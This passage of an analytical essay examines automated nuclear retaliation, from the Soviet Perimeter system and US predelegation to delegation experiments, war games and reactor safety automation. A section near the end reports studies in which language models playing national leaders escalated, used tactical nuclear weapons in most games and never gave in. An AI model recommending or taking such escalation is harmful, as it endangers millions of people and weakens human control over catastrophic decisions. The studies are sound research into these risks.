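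There is also no public record of Perimeter slowing a real decision. It came too late for the false alarm of September 1983, because the test Blair described took place more than a year later. It existed in January 1995, when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack and alerted President Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin waited, but no released record shows that anyone switched Perimeter on or that its existence influenced him. The claim that it gave leaders more time to decide rests on what its builders said they intended, and they have reason to describe a doomsday machine as a safety device.

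### The secrecy

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter. Even George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it entered service, knew nothing about it. Thompson gave three reasons for the secrecy. Soviet officials were secretive by habit and didn't even tell their own arms negotiators. An opponent who knew about the system might find a way to disable or trick it. Thompson also thought its main purpose was to restrain the Soviet side, which did not require the Americans to know.

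Secrecy is consistent with a system meant to reassure its owner, but also with other purposes, such as protecting a backup transmitter from attack. But Belyakov wanted to announce the automatic version, "with a notification to the adversary". So at least one senior official cared about deterring the Americans, which a secret commitment could not do.

Secrecy inside the government could also weaken the calming effect, because only leaders who knew about the system and trusted it would feel free to wait. If the General Staff knew Perimeter well but a new general secretary had heard about it only once, in a briefing, it might have done little to calm the person under the most pressure.

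### The risk of an accident

Blair thought it impossible to know the risk that Perimeter would launch weapons by accident, but wrote that it "clearly increases in a nuclear crisis". The most obvious reason is that leaders would switch Perimeter on only in a crisis, and switching it on released part of the unlock codes. A crisis could also make the other conditions for a launch easier to meet.

Suppose, using invented figures, that while Perimeter is on, the chance of a false reading of a nuclear explosion is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of losing contact with the leadership is 1 in 100. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both happening together is 1 in 100,000. If a conventional war then begins and bombs falling on military communications raise the chance of losing contact to 1 in 2, the combined chance becomes 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher, although the sensors are no worse. The duty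 officers might still refuse to launch, but a condition that seems very hard to meet in peacetime may not be in wartime.

A single event could also satisfy both conditions. Sensors would correctly detect an accidental nuclear explosion at a command centre, but the explosion would kill the people who could explain it. Analysts at RAND list a false attack warning from "Dead Hand" as one of three ways in which Russia and the United States could unintentionally enter a nuclear war. They describe the system as allowing a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. This description leaves open how far duty officers would restrain it.

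Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that the system was still in place but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Keeping it switched off most of the time is its best protection against accidents, because a sensor fault is harmless while it is off.

### A machine that withheld permission

Another part of the Soviet command system restrained leaders more directly. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the supreme commander could not send the launch order or the codes until the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal, which required ground radars to confirm satellite detections. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order staff to generate the signal by hand, so no leader could start a nuclear war alone.

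Here automation could prevent a hasty launch but could not start one. If the description is right, the 1983 satellite alarm alone could not have unlocked the missiles, however frightened the leaders had been. But in a real attack, a leader would have had to wait for the radars, which would have left less time to decide.

### Authority given in advance

The United States prepared for the possible loss of its president mainly by giving people authority in advance to respond. Thompson compared Perimeter to the American command post that was kept in the air around the clock, from which officers could respond if Washington was destroyed. Unlike the Soviet Union, the United States told its opponent about this arrangement.

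President Eisenhower approved a general predelegation of nuclear authority in 1957, and senior commanders received detailed instructions at the end of 1959. They could use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president. Blair reports that variants of these arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s. The conditions resembled Perimeter's, since commanders had to have lost contact with the national authorities and seen signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He calls the result an American doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" but more people able to launch.

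A general can notice things that a machine's designers never thought of, and can wait for more information. On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, at the same moment. The lines were supposed to be independent, so an attack seemed possible. Officers put bomber crews on alert, but an aircraft near Thule confirmed that the base was intact. All the lines had run through a single relay station in Colorado, which had broken down. A machine that treated the lost contact as proof of an attack would have been wrong, and could have corrected the error only if it had been built to check with a nearby aircraft.

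Orders written in advance can be as rigid as software. Until October 1968, American instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them was responsible or the attack was an accident. A commander following these instructions could have attacked a country that had done nothing, even if every sensor had worked correctly. President Johnson then approved changes that allowed a more limited response.

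Predelegation reduces a president's fear that the country will be unable to respond, but it increases the number of people who might launch by mistake. Blair called for new presidential guidance that would revoke any predelegated authority to launch and prepare for separating warheads from their missiles. Separation gives everyone more time because crews need hours to refit the warheads before they can launch. However, an opponent that kept its own warheads fitted would gain an advantage.

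### Letters of last resort

Soon after taking office, a new British prime minister handwrites letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays in a safe aboard its submarine. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

The prime minister can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use personal judgement, or to place the submarine under an ally's command. The commander must first establish that the government no longer exists. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

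The letters let a prime minister decide how to respond to a nuclear attack before one happens, with days to think and advice from officials. The submarine's commander also has time, because a hidden submarine doesn't have to fire before warheads land. If the radio goes silent because of a power cut, the commander can keep listening until the signal returns.

Most of this safety comes from the submarine, since a letter in a missile silo would have to be read within minutes or not at all. The prime minister also has to decide without knowing who will attack, how, or why. The letters guarantee only that instructions exist, and an opponent can't know whether those instructions order retaliation. This uncertainty may be enough to deter an attack while leaving a prime minister who objects to killing millions of people for revenge free to refuse.

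No commander has ever had to open one, so there is no evidence of how well the arrangement would work.

### An order that somebody can recall

In a 2019 article for the Carnegie Endowment, James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a policy called "decide under attack". Besides launching at once or giving no order, a president who received a warning of an attack could give an order to retaliate that would take effect hours later unless somebody recalled it. The order would have to be carried out by forces that could survive the attack, above all submarines.

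Winnefeld considers four cases, because the attack may or may not be real and the president may or may not launch. If it is real and the president launches, the silo-based missiles escape destruction. If it is real and the president waits, those missiles are lost but the submarines survive, although the president may die before ordering them to fire. If the attack is not real, waiting does no harm, while launching starts a nuclear war.

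| President's choice | The attack is real | The attack is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Silo-based missiles escape; retaliation begins | Nuclear war by mistake |
| Wait and give no order | Silo-based missiles are lost; retaliation may depend on a successor | Nothing happens |
| Give a delayed order | Silo-based missiles are lost; surviving forces retaliate later | Nothing happens if the recall gets through |

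The delayed order makes waiting easier to accept when nobody yet knows whether an attack is real, because if it is, retaliation no longer depends on a successor. The president still has to act within minutes, but the irreversible decision comes several hours later, when it will be obvious whether any warheads have landed. A surviving president could then cancel the order, reduce it, or aim it at someone else.

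The weakness of a delayed order, shown in the bottom right of the table, is that the order to stop it might fail. The planners of Perimeter rejected an automatic launch after a countdown for the same reason, and having people carry out the delayed order doesn't remove the problem.

In a false alarm, the recall should be easy to send. No warheads have landed, so the transmitters are intact and operators can repeat the message for hours. A real attack may destroy the transmitters, but the president would then probably want the order to go ahead. The recall is therefore most likely to fail when it is least needed, but it could still fail when it is needed if sabotage or a computer attack caused both the false warning and the break in communications, or if a small accidental strike destroyed the command centre.

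Suppose six submarines have received the delayed order and each has a 99% chance of receiving the recall. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one submarine misses the recall is about 6%. At 99.9% each, it is 0.6%. One submarine carries enough warheads to start a full-scale war. The president would not know whether any had missed the recall, because submarines on patrol listen without replying to avoid revealing their position.

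Presidents might also give a delayed order more readily than an immediate one. Suppose that without the policy a president would launch in 1 of every 10 serious false alarms, and that with it the president would never launch at once but would give a delayed order in 9 of every 10. If 6% of the recalls fail, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.9 × 6%, or 5.4%, about half the original 10%. If more than about 11% of recalls fail, the policy makes a mistaken launch more likely, so its value depends as much on a reliable radio link as on the president's willingness to wait.

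Most of this risk would be removed if the order also required submarine commanders to confirm nuclear explosions on American soil before they fired. If a recall were lost after a false alarm, the commanders would find no explosions and would not fire. Perimeter reportedly had this condition, and British commanders make similar checks. The condition would also slow retaliation after a real attack, since confirming an explosion from under the sea takes time, but a submarine commander can wait hours.

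### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed an AI system for the United States because they worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive before a president could respond. The system would detect an attack, choose among preset responses and direct the forces.

The proposed American system borrows Perimeter's name but is nearly the opposite of Perimeter as its builders described it. Perimeter was meant to let leaders wait. A system that responds before the warheads land would preserve the ability to retaliate by taking the decision away from the person who was supposed to use the extra time. If the American system acted only after the leadership was dead, it could serve the same purpose as Perimeter, but it would not need to be fast, and speed was the main reason for proposing it.

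Luke O'Brien replied in *War on the Rocks*, which had published the proposal, that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, also rejected the idea, and said nuclear command was the one area where an enthusiast for military AI should pause.

Two objections seem decisive against a system that acts on warning. First, it would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so its designers would have to train and test it on simulations, and a simulation that leaked into a live display has already caused an alarm. Second, new missiles don't shorten the time that American submarines can wait. The remaining problem is getting a valid order to the submarines after the president's death, and predelegation or a delayed order could do that without giving software the power to launch.

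### North Korea's law

In September 2022, North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear policy that provides for automatic retaliation. One article gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. It also requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command and control system. The targets include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command.

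The law is probably aimed at Seoul and Washington. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership if war breaks out, and the law is a warning that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear reply. The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, but North Korea made its commitment public, which it had to do to deter anyone.

The word "automatically" need not mean that a machine is involved. The law does not specify any sensors, computers or duty crew, and officers with sealed orders could carry it out. If Kim has sole command, a reply without him is possible only if somebody else already has the authority and the codes, or can get them very quickly. That would be predelegation, and Kim has strong reasons not to trust subordinates with the power to launch.

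The trigger is also much looser than that of the Soviet Perimeter system, which reportedly required both nuclear explosions and lost contact. The North Korean law requires only that an attack endanger the command system, and the attack may be conventional. The law also allows nuclear use when the leadership judges that an attack on it is imminent. An officer who took the text literally might launch after an air strike on a headquarters or a computer attack on the military network, while Kim was still alive and trying to end the fighting.

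The law also doesn't require that officer to wait. If guaranteed retaliation began only hours after the leadership fell silent, Kim could hold back during an ambiguous alarm, but an immediate strike leaves no time to discover that a telephone line has failed. The threat of an immediate strike may make an enemy hesitate before attacking the leadership, but it doesn't give North Korean commanders more time to decide.

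## Survey experiments, laboratory games and war games

Nobody has seen a government respond to a threat like North Korea's in a real crisis, but researchers have asked people to imagine a similar one. For *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran three survey experiments in Britain, the last with Members of Parliament (MPs).

### An automated threat over Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a fellow NATO member that Britain is bound to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

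One group of respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Another read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was switched on.

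The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the British public. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and automation raised the average estimate by 12.3 percentage points. Automation also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 10.9% to 20%. But between 42% and 47% of each group still supported using force.

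Respondents also estimated that the risk of a mistaken launch when NATO had done nothing was more than 13 points higher with the automated system.

The wording of the first survey may have exaggerated the contrast, because a real system might let Putin cancel a launch. The second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, therefore left out the sentences about who would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable and more prone to accidents. They also seemed more willing to back down, but this difference was too small to rule out chance.

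In October 2024, 117 MPs read both versions in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten MPs. But they put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39% in both versions, and they didn't think the automated system was more likely to cause an accident.

This combination is odd, because somebody who weighs only the odds and the damage should make the same choice in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down to a machine. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. MPs who read both versions could also have guessed what the researchers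 were comparing, although other studies have found that this usually has little effect on the results.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest and note that a government might bluff about having such a system. In the survey scenarios, intelligence agencies confirmed the threat, which removed this doubt, so the effect in a real crisis could well be smaller.

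An automated threat might also backfire later if the target responds by rearming. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), included a group who read a vaguer threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Compared with this group, people who read the automated threat saw Russia as more dangerous, wanted more military spending and were less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. But their views didn't differ significantly from those of people who read the nuclear threat that Putin controlled. The extra hostility therefore seems to come from the nuclear threat itself, with automation adding little.

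These experiments provide evidence about coercion, not about time to deliberate. Respondents imagined being the machine's target, and nobody asked them whether owning it would let Putin wait longer. The machine would probably leave him less time, like any system that launches on warning. Respondents also had no deadline and no option of striking Russia first, so we don't know whether the public's fear of an accidental launch would make a government hurry, as it could in Schelling's models, or make it more careful.

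### Attacking out of fear

The fear of losing the chance to act is easier to reproduce in a laboratory. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game in which two strangers each receive some money and see a red button on a computer screen. If neither presses the button before time runs out, both keep all their money. The first to press it pays a small amount, but the other player loses much more and can no longer press.

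In the original game each player had 1,500 yen. A player who pressed the button first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000. Nobody could make money by pressing, so the only reasons to do it were spite and fear. To separate the two, the researchers added a condition in which only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear from the other.

Almost half of the players attacked when both players could, but only 1 in 26 attacked when the other player could not. Fear of being attacked therefore explains nearly all of the attacks.

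Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and smaller sums. Each student had 1,000 yen and could lose 500. The share who pressed fell to 19.3%. The researchers had grouped the students by which of two painters they preferred, but students pressed at similar rates whether or not the other player was in their group. About 30% of the men pressed, compared with 5% of the women.

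Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes leaving the button alone as clearly the better choice. That is true if both players leave it alone, but otherwise it depends on the probability, q, that the other player presses. Suppose that when both players press, each is equally likely to be first. In the original game, waiting is then worth 1,500 − 1,000q yen on average and pressing is worth 1,400 − 450q, so pressing is better when q is above 18%. With the smaller sums, waiting is worth 1,000 − 500q and pressing is worth 900 − 200q, so the threshold is 33%.

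| Game | Pressing pays if the other player's chance of pressing is above | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,500 yen each | 18% | Almost half |
| Repeat, 1,000 yen each | 33% | 19.3% |

In the original game, the frightened players were right to press, but only because so many others were frightened too. In the repeat, they would have done better to wait. The threshold works like Ellsberg's critical risk, and the players seem to have responded to it at least roughly, since fewer attacked when they had less to lose by being attacked.

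The original game allowed players about a minute, and the repeat allowed students 30 seconds. Yet according to Mifune and colleagues, almost everybody who attacked in the original game did so within the first second. A longer time limit wouldn't have helped these players, because the other player could attack at any moment. Knowing that nobody could attack them did stop people from attacking.

This supports the idea that people hurry because they are afraid of losing the chance to act. However, the researchers removed that fear by disarming the other player, which a government in a crisis can't usually do. With guaranteed retaliation, the victim would still lose the money but could hit back afterwards, and the attacker would know this in advance. The red-button game doesn't test this, because the first press permanently takes away the victim's button.

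A variation of the game offers some support for holding actions. In *War or Peace?*, a study of players in the United States, China and Japan, researchers let people who had chosen the red button, which stood for an offensive strike, switch to a blue one, which stood for a defensive strike. More than half switched in each country. Only 15% of Chinese participants stayed with the red button when facing a Japanese player, and 24% of Japanese participants did so when facing a Chinese player. Apparently, many people who attack when they have no other way to protect themselves will take a more defensive step if one is available.

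Fear may not explain every attack. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that attacks were most common when a group of three faced one person. They had expected people to attack most often when facing a group of three, because groups seem more threatening. Governments also decide in groups, so the behaviour of two students in separate cubicles may be a poor guide to what a cabinet would do.

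### Choosing in advance

Anyone who automates a response has to choose it before knowing what the other side will do. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested whether choosing in advance changes how much people cooperate.

Six players each receive 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds they can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. Paying 2 units every round is a fair share, but each player would rather let the others pay.

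Some groups played the game themselves. In other groups, each player chose one of five simple computer programs to play for them, or adjusted the settings of a program. For example, a program could pay 4 units whenever the other five players had paid less than 10 in the previous round. The players then watched but could not change anything.

| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
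| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Programs that people chose from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Programs that people adjusted themselves | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 68.8% |

Altogether, 20 of the 23 groups that used only programs succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 groups of people. With so few groups, a gap at least this large in favour of the programs would appear about one time in six even if choosing in advance made no difference.

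Fernández Domingos and colleagues think that a program helps because it keeps its owner to a plan. People who play round by round may be tempted to stop paying, or may stop because they feel betrayed. Even so, most players said afterwards that they would rather make their own decisions next time. People in mixed groups that failed also tended to blame the programs. Eighty percent of them thought that humans had paid more, when the programs had in fact paid slightly more.

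A larger follow-up gave a less favourable result. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, studied 460 people in groups of four with a target of 80 units. They lowered the risk of losing everything to 50%, so that a group might reasonably take the chance. People who used programs contributed to the fund in more rounds than people who played directly. But when players could choose among five amounts instead of three, 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target, and significantly fewer of those that used programs did.

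The programs' weakness was that nobody could correct them during the game. When players could choose from only three amounts, the groups with programs paid in an average of 92 units, 12 more than they needed. The researchers then unexpectedly let everyone play again. People adjusted their programs, and the average fell to almost exactly 80.

Choosing in advance therefore made people more willing to cooperate but didn't reliably make their groups more successful. The second game shows how useful it is to see a program fail and then correct it, but the owner of a nuclear retaliation system would probably not get that chance.

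The players also had no enemy. They were choosing how much to give to a shared fund, and someone who programs a generous contribution might still program a harsh response to an attack. These experiments support the idea that deciding beforehand can protect people from temptation and resentment, but they don't show that the decisions would be peaceful.

### Taking a machine's advice

Whether software that analyzes warnings faster helps a leader depends on how people use its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries use advice from software.

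Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They usually then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after getting its advice. The figure was 25% for people with some knowledge and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people trust a machine more, while greater knowledge seems to make them more cautious. People who had done well in the practice rounds were also less likely to change their answers.

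In the harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 points more likely to change their answer after advice from the AI. The researchers made these rounds harder both by shortening the time and by hiding more of the aircraft, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from having less time.

Soldiers may behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. The advice was correct in many of those trials, so these figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following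 it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were also better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets were still less likely to follow bad advice after Kahn and colleagues accounted for this. They had also had more time to get used to AI, because they took the survey in 2025 and the public took it in 2022.

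Both groups much more often made the opposite mistake, keeping their own answer when the AI's advice was correct. They did this in about 45% of trials, although some may simply have been confident in what they saw. Training seems to have reduced misplaced trust but not misplaced distrust. In a missile warning centre, misplaced distrust could lead staff to ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm.

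### Expert opinion and war games

Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers for *Emerging technology and nuclear security*. They concluded that new technologies make nuclear deterrence less stable but may also create opportunities. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority of the experts thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended escalation.

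VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020) records that Onderco and Zutt presented their findings in October 2020, so the experts answered before today's language models existed. None of them had seen AI used in a nuclear crisis. Their agreement is a good reason for caution, but they could also agree because they had read the same books and articles. A general question about new technologies also groups automatic launch with better sensors, which may have opposite effects on how much time a leader has to decide.

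In a war game, people play officials or commanders in an invented crisis, and their choices affect what happens next. RAND ran such a game with AI and autonomous forces for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

The players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve and put pressure on the opponent. The study also suggested that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down. A single game can show that something might happen, but not how often.

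*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, gives less reason for alarm. In games run for the study in 2023, experienced players faced a crisis with a rival whose level of AI was varied at random. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies the players chose. This could mean that AI matters less than people fear, or that a description of a rival's software is too abstract to influence players busy with a crisis.

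*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a much larger war game, with 580 players, about cyberattacks on the systems that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether players would strike early if they feared that such an attack could stop them from giving orders.

Players with vulnerable command systems turned to predelegation or automation, but their fear gave them no immediate incentive to strike first. Players who were confident that their own cyber weapons would work posed the greater danger, because their confidence encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

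That reaction resembles what the Soviet Union and the United States did when they feared losing their leaders. It suggests that people value a guaranteed response when they doubt their own communications. But the game also weakens part of the case for guaranteeing a response, because a guarantee is less useful for preventing hasty attacks if frightened players don't rush to attack even without one.

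The contrast with the red-button game may be due to the different consequences of a mistake. Attacking a harmless stranger cost 100 yen, so even a small fear could justify it. Starting a nuclear war by mistake would be a catastrophe, so players may have accepted considerable danger before they considered starting one. Real leaders might be more careful or more frightened than the players.

*Cyber operations and nuclear stability*, a 2026 article, argues that the layout of a command network also affects the risk of nuclear escalation. Having a few central points handle most of the information makes a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate escalation. A complicated network carries a greater risk of unintended escalation. An automatic backup might therefore make a central command post less important but the whole network harder to understand.

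### Language models as players

Researchers have also let language models play the leaders. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, all now long out of date, control eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons.

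In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which have also since been replaced. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when there was no fixed end but much more aggressive when the crisis had a known final turn. This looks like the behaviour of a leader who is about to lose the chance to act. However, the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think about each one. A model also has no fear of dying, so the same behaviour may have a different cause.

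Payne's games put two nuclear powers in a severe confrontation and offered nuclear weapons as a possible move, so the 95% figure does not estimate how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Models are trained on novels and strategy books as well as history, and they may respond as if the exercise were a story or a game to win. A different description of the crisis or list of moves could change the result considerably.

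The games are more useful as a warning about asking a model for advice. If a model tends to recommend escalation, a president with only a few minutes may not have time to find out why. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that, as far as outsiders could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command.

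### Testing the claim directly

Few of these studies measured haste, and none compared the decision times of people who had an automatic backup with those of people who didn't.

| Study | What the researchers changed or observed | Evidence about time or haste |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Whether a person or a machine controls the launch | None |
| Simunovic and colleagues | Whether the other player could attack | Nearly all attacks came within a second |
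| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Whether people chose in advance | None |
| Horowitz and Kahn | The source and reliability of advice | Shorter deadlines, but combined with harder images |
| RAND | How players used autonomous forces | Machine speed led to unintended escalation |
| Schneider and colleagues | How players reacted to cyber threats to nuclear command | Fear did not lead to early attacks |

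The red-button game comes closest to a direct test, and a few changes would make it one. Suppose a player sees an alarm that is 80% likely to be real and has a minute to respond. The player can check a new sensor reading every 15 seconds. If the attack is real, it may disable the player's button at any moment, so a player who waits for more evidence risks losing the chance to respond.

Responding to a false alarm costs the player £10, and failing to respond to a real attack costs £5. On the first evidence alone, the alarm has a 20% chance of being false, so responding has an expected cost of £2 and losing the chance to respond has an expected cost of £4. A player without a backup therefore has a good reason to press early.

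The researchers would divide the players at random into four groups:

- Players in the first group have no backup.
- In the second group, a machine responds after the attack has landed if the player hasn't, and it works nine times out of ten. The expected cost of waiting falls from £4 to 40p.
- In the third group there is no machine, but the player has a spare button that survives the attack nine times out of ten, much like a missile submarine.
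- In the fourth group, a machine responds to the alarm itself after 20 seconds unless the player cancels it.

The researchers would record when each player responded, how many readings the player looked at, and how often the player was right. They need to measure these separately because a player with a backup might take longer without checking anything. Some sessions should also give players only 20 seconds, with readings that arrive faster but are just as clear, to separate the effect of haste from the effect of poor evidence.

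If 50% of players without a backup responded before the second reading, and 35% of players with the machine did, researchers would need about 170 players in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is well within the size of the studies described here.

Later versions could add a human opponent who can attack first, and tell only some opponents about the machine. Players could also decide when to switch it on, knowing that it sometimes fires by mistake. This would show whether people who trust the machine as a backup start switching it on over minor scares.

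Students playing for £10 may not make the decisions a president would, so military officers and former officials would need to play as well. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that governments and other funders should invest in experimental war games of this sort to see how people and AI make decisions together under pressure.

The most informative comparison would be between the second and third groups. If players with the machine waited longer than players with no backup, but no longer than players with the spare button, the extra time would come from having a response that survives the attack, and automating that response would add no more time.

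## Automatic protection in reactors, stock exchanges and missile defence

Nobody has run that experiment, but power companies, stock exchanges and armies have decades of experience with machines that act first and leave people to decide what to do next. The people in charge faced real losses, unlike players in a game.

### Half an hour in the control room

When sensors in a nuclear reactor detect a dangerous change, such as a sudden rise in power, the protection system drops control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay (about 6% of full power at first and 1.5% an hour later), so the system also starts pumps to keep the core under water if cooling fails.

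Shutting down a reactor automatically gives its operators time to decide what to do next. If the alarm was false, the company loses some electricity sales and restarts the reactor. Engineers can also make the trigger very reliable. In a common arrangement, four separate channels measure the same thing, and any two can shut the reactor down. If each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm, and their errors are unrelated, the chance of a false shutdown is about 6 in a million. If each also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real fault, the chance that the system misses it is about 4 in a billion, because at least three channels would have to fail. A defect shared by all four channels would make both errors much more likely, so designers also combine different kinds of sensor.

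Regulators don't want a nuclear plant's safety to depend on a quick human reaction. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, says that no human action should be necessary for about the first 30 minutes. German standards have long used the same rule, and the association of Western European regulators uses it too. ANVS's *Handreiking VOBK* (2025), a draft Dutch guideline, extends it to all nuclear installations, though designers may depart from it with justification.

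According to ONR, the 30-minute rule rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make a mistake just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms at once and don't yet understand the situation. The risk falls as they get time to reach a considered decision. The 30 minutes are not a measurement of how long operators need, and people can act sooner if a job needs no diagnosis. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm only has to stop the crane.

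Suppose a fault appears on the control panel and somebody must start a backup pump within 50 minutes. The operators need 20 minutes to diagnose the fault and 10 minutes to start the pump. The British method assumes that they don't begin starting the pump until minute 30, even if they have already diagnosed the fault, so they finish at minute 40 with 10 minutes to spare. If the diagnosis takes 45 minutes, they finish at minute 55, which is too late. The designers must then automate the pump or find another way to give the operators more time, such as a bigger tank of cooling water.

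The same calculation applies to a president facing a missile attack. A bigger tank gives the reactor's operators more time to act, much as submarines give a president more time to decide.

The rule also limits what people may do in the first half-hour. They can start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to turn down a system that is working correctly while sensor readings still show that it is needed.

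### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows the reason for that limit. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. Instead, much of the core was out of the water for long periods, and part of it melted.

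The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, because the steam at the top cushions changes in pressure. They concluded that the reactor had too much water when it was losing water. A light on the panel showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, but it seemed to show that the valve had closed.

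Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. One of them says in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, "we were told to do it that way". Their reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core survived.

At Three Mile Island the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The operators had much more time than a missile warning allows, but they spent it acting on a wrong diagnosis. The leak stopped after a supervisor arrived for the next shift and suggested closing a second valve on the same pipe. He had no better instruments, but he had not spent the night believing that the reactor was too full. A president with ten extra minutes might gain more from an adviser who hadn't yet formed a view than from another look at the same screen.

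ONR warns inspectors that the time available is never the only influence on how well operators perform, and may not be the most important. Training, procedures and display design also matter.

Three Mile Island also seems to support taking decisions away from people, since the automatic system responded correctly and the operators made the mistake. This works in a reactor because engineers know in advance that stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core is the safer choice in almost any emergency. A missile warning has no such default response, so a launch system that officers couldn't interrupt would lose its main protection against a false alarm.

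### Trading halts

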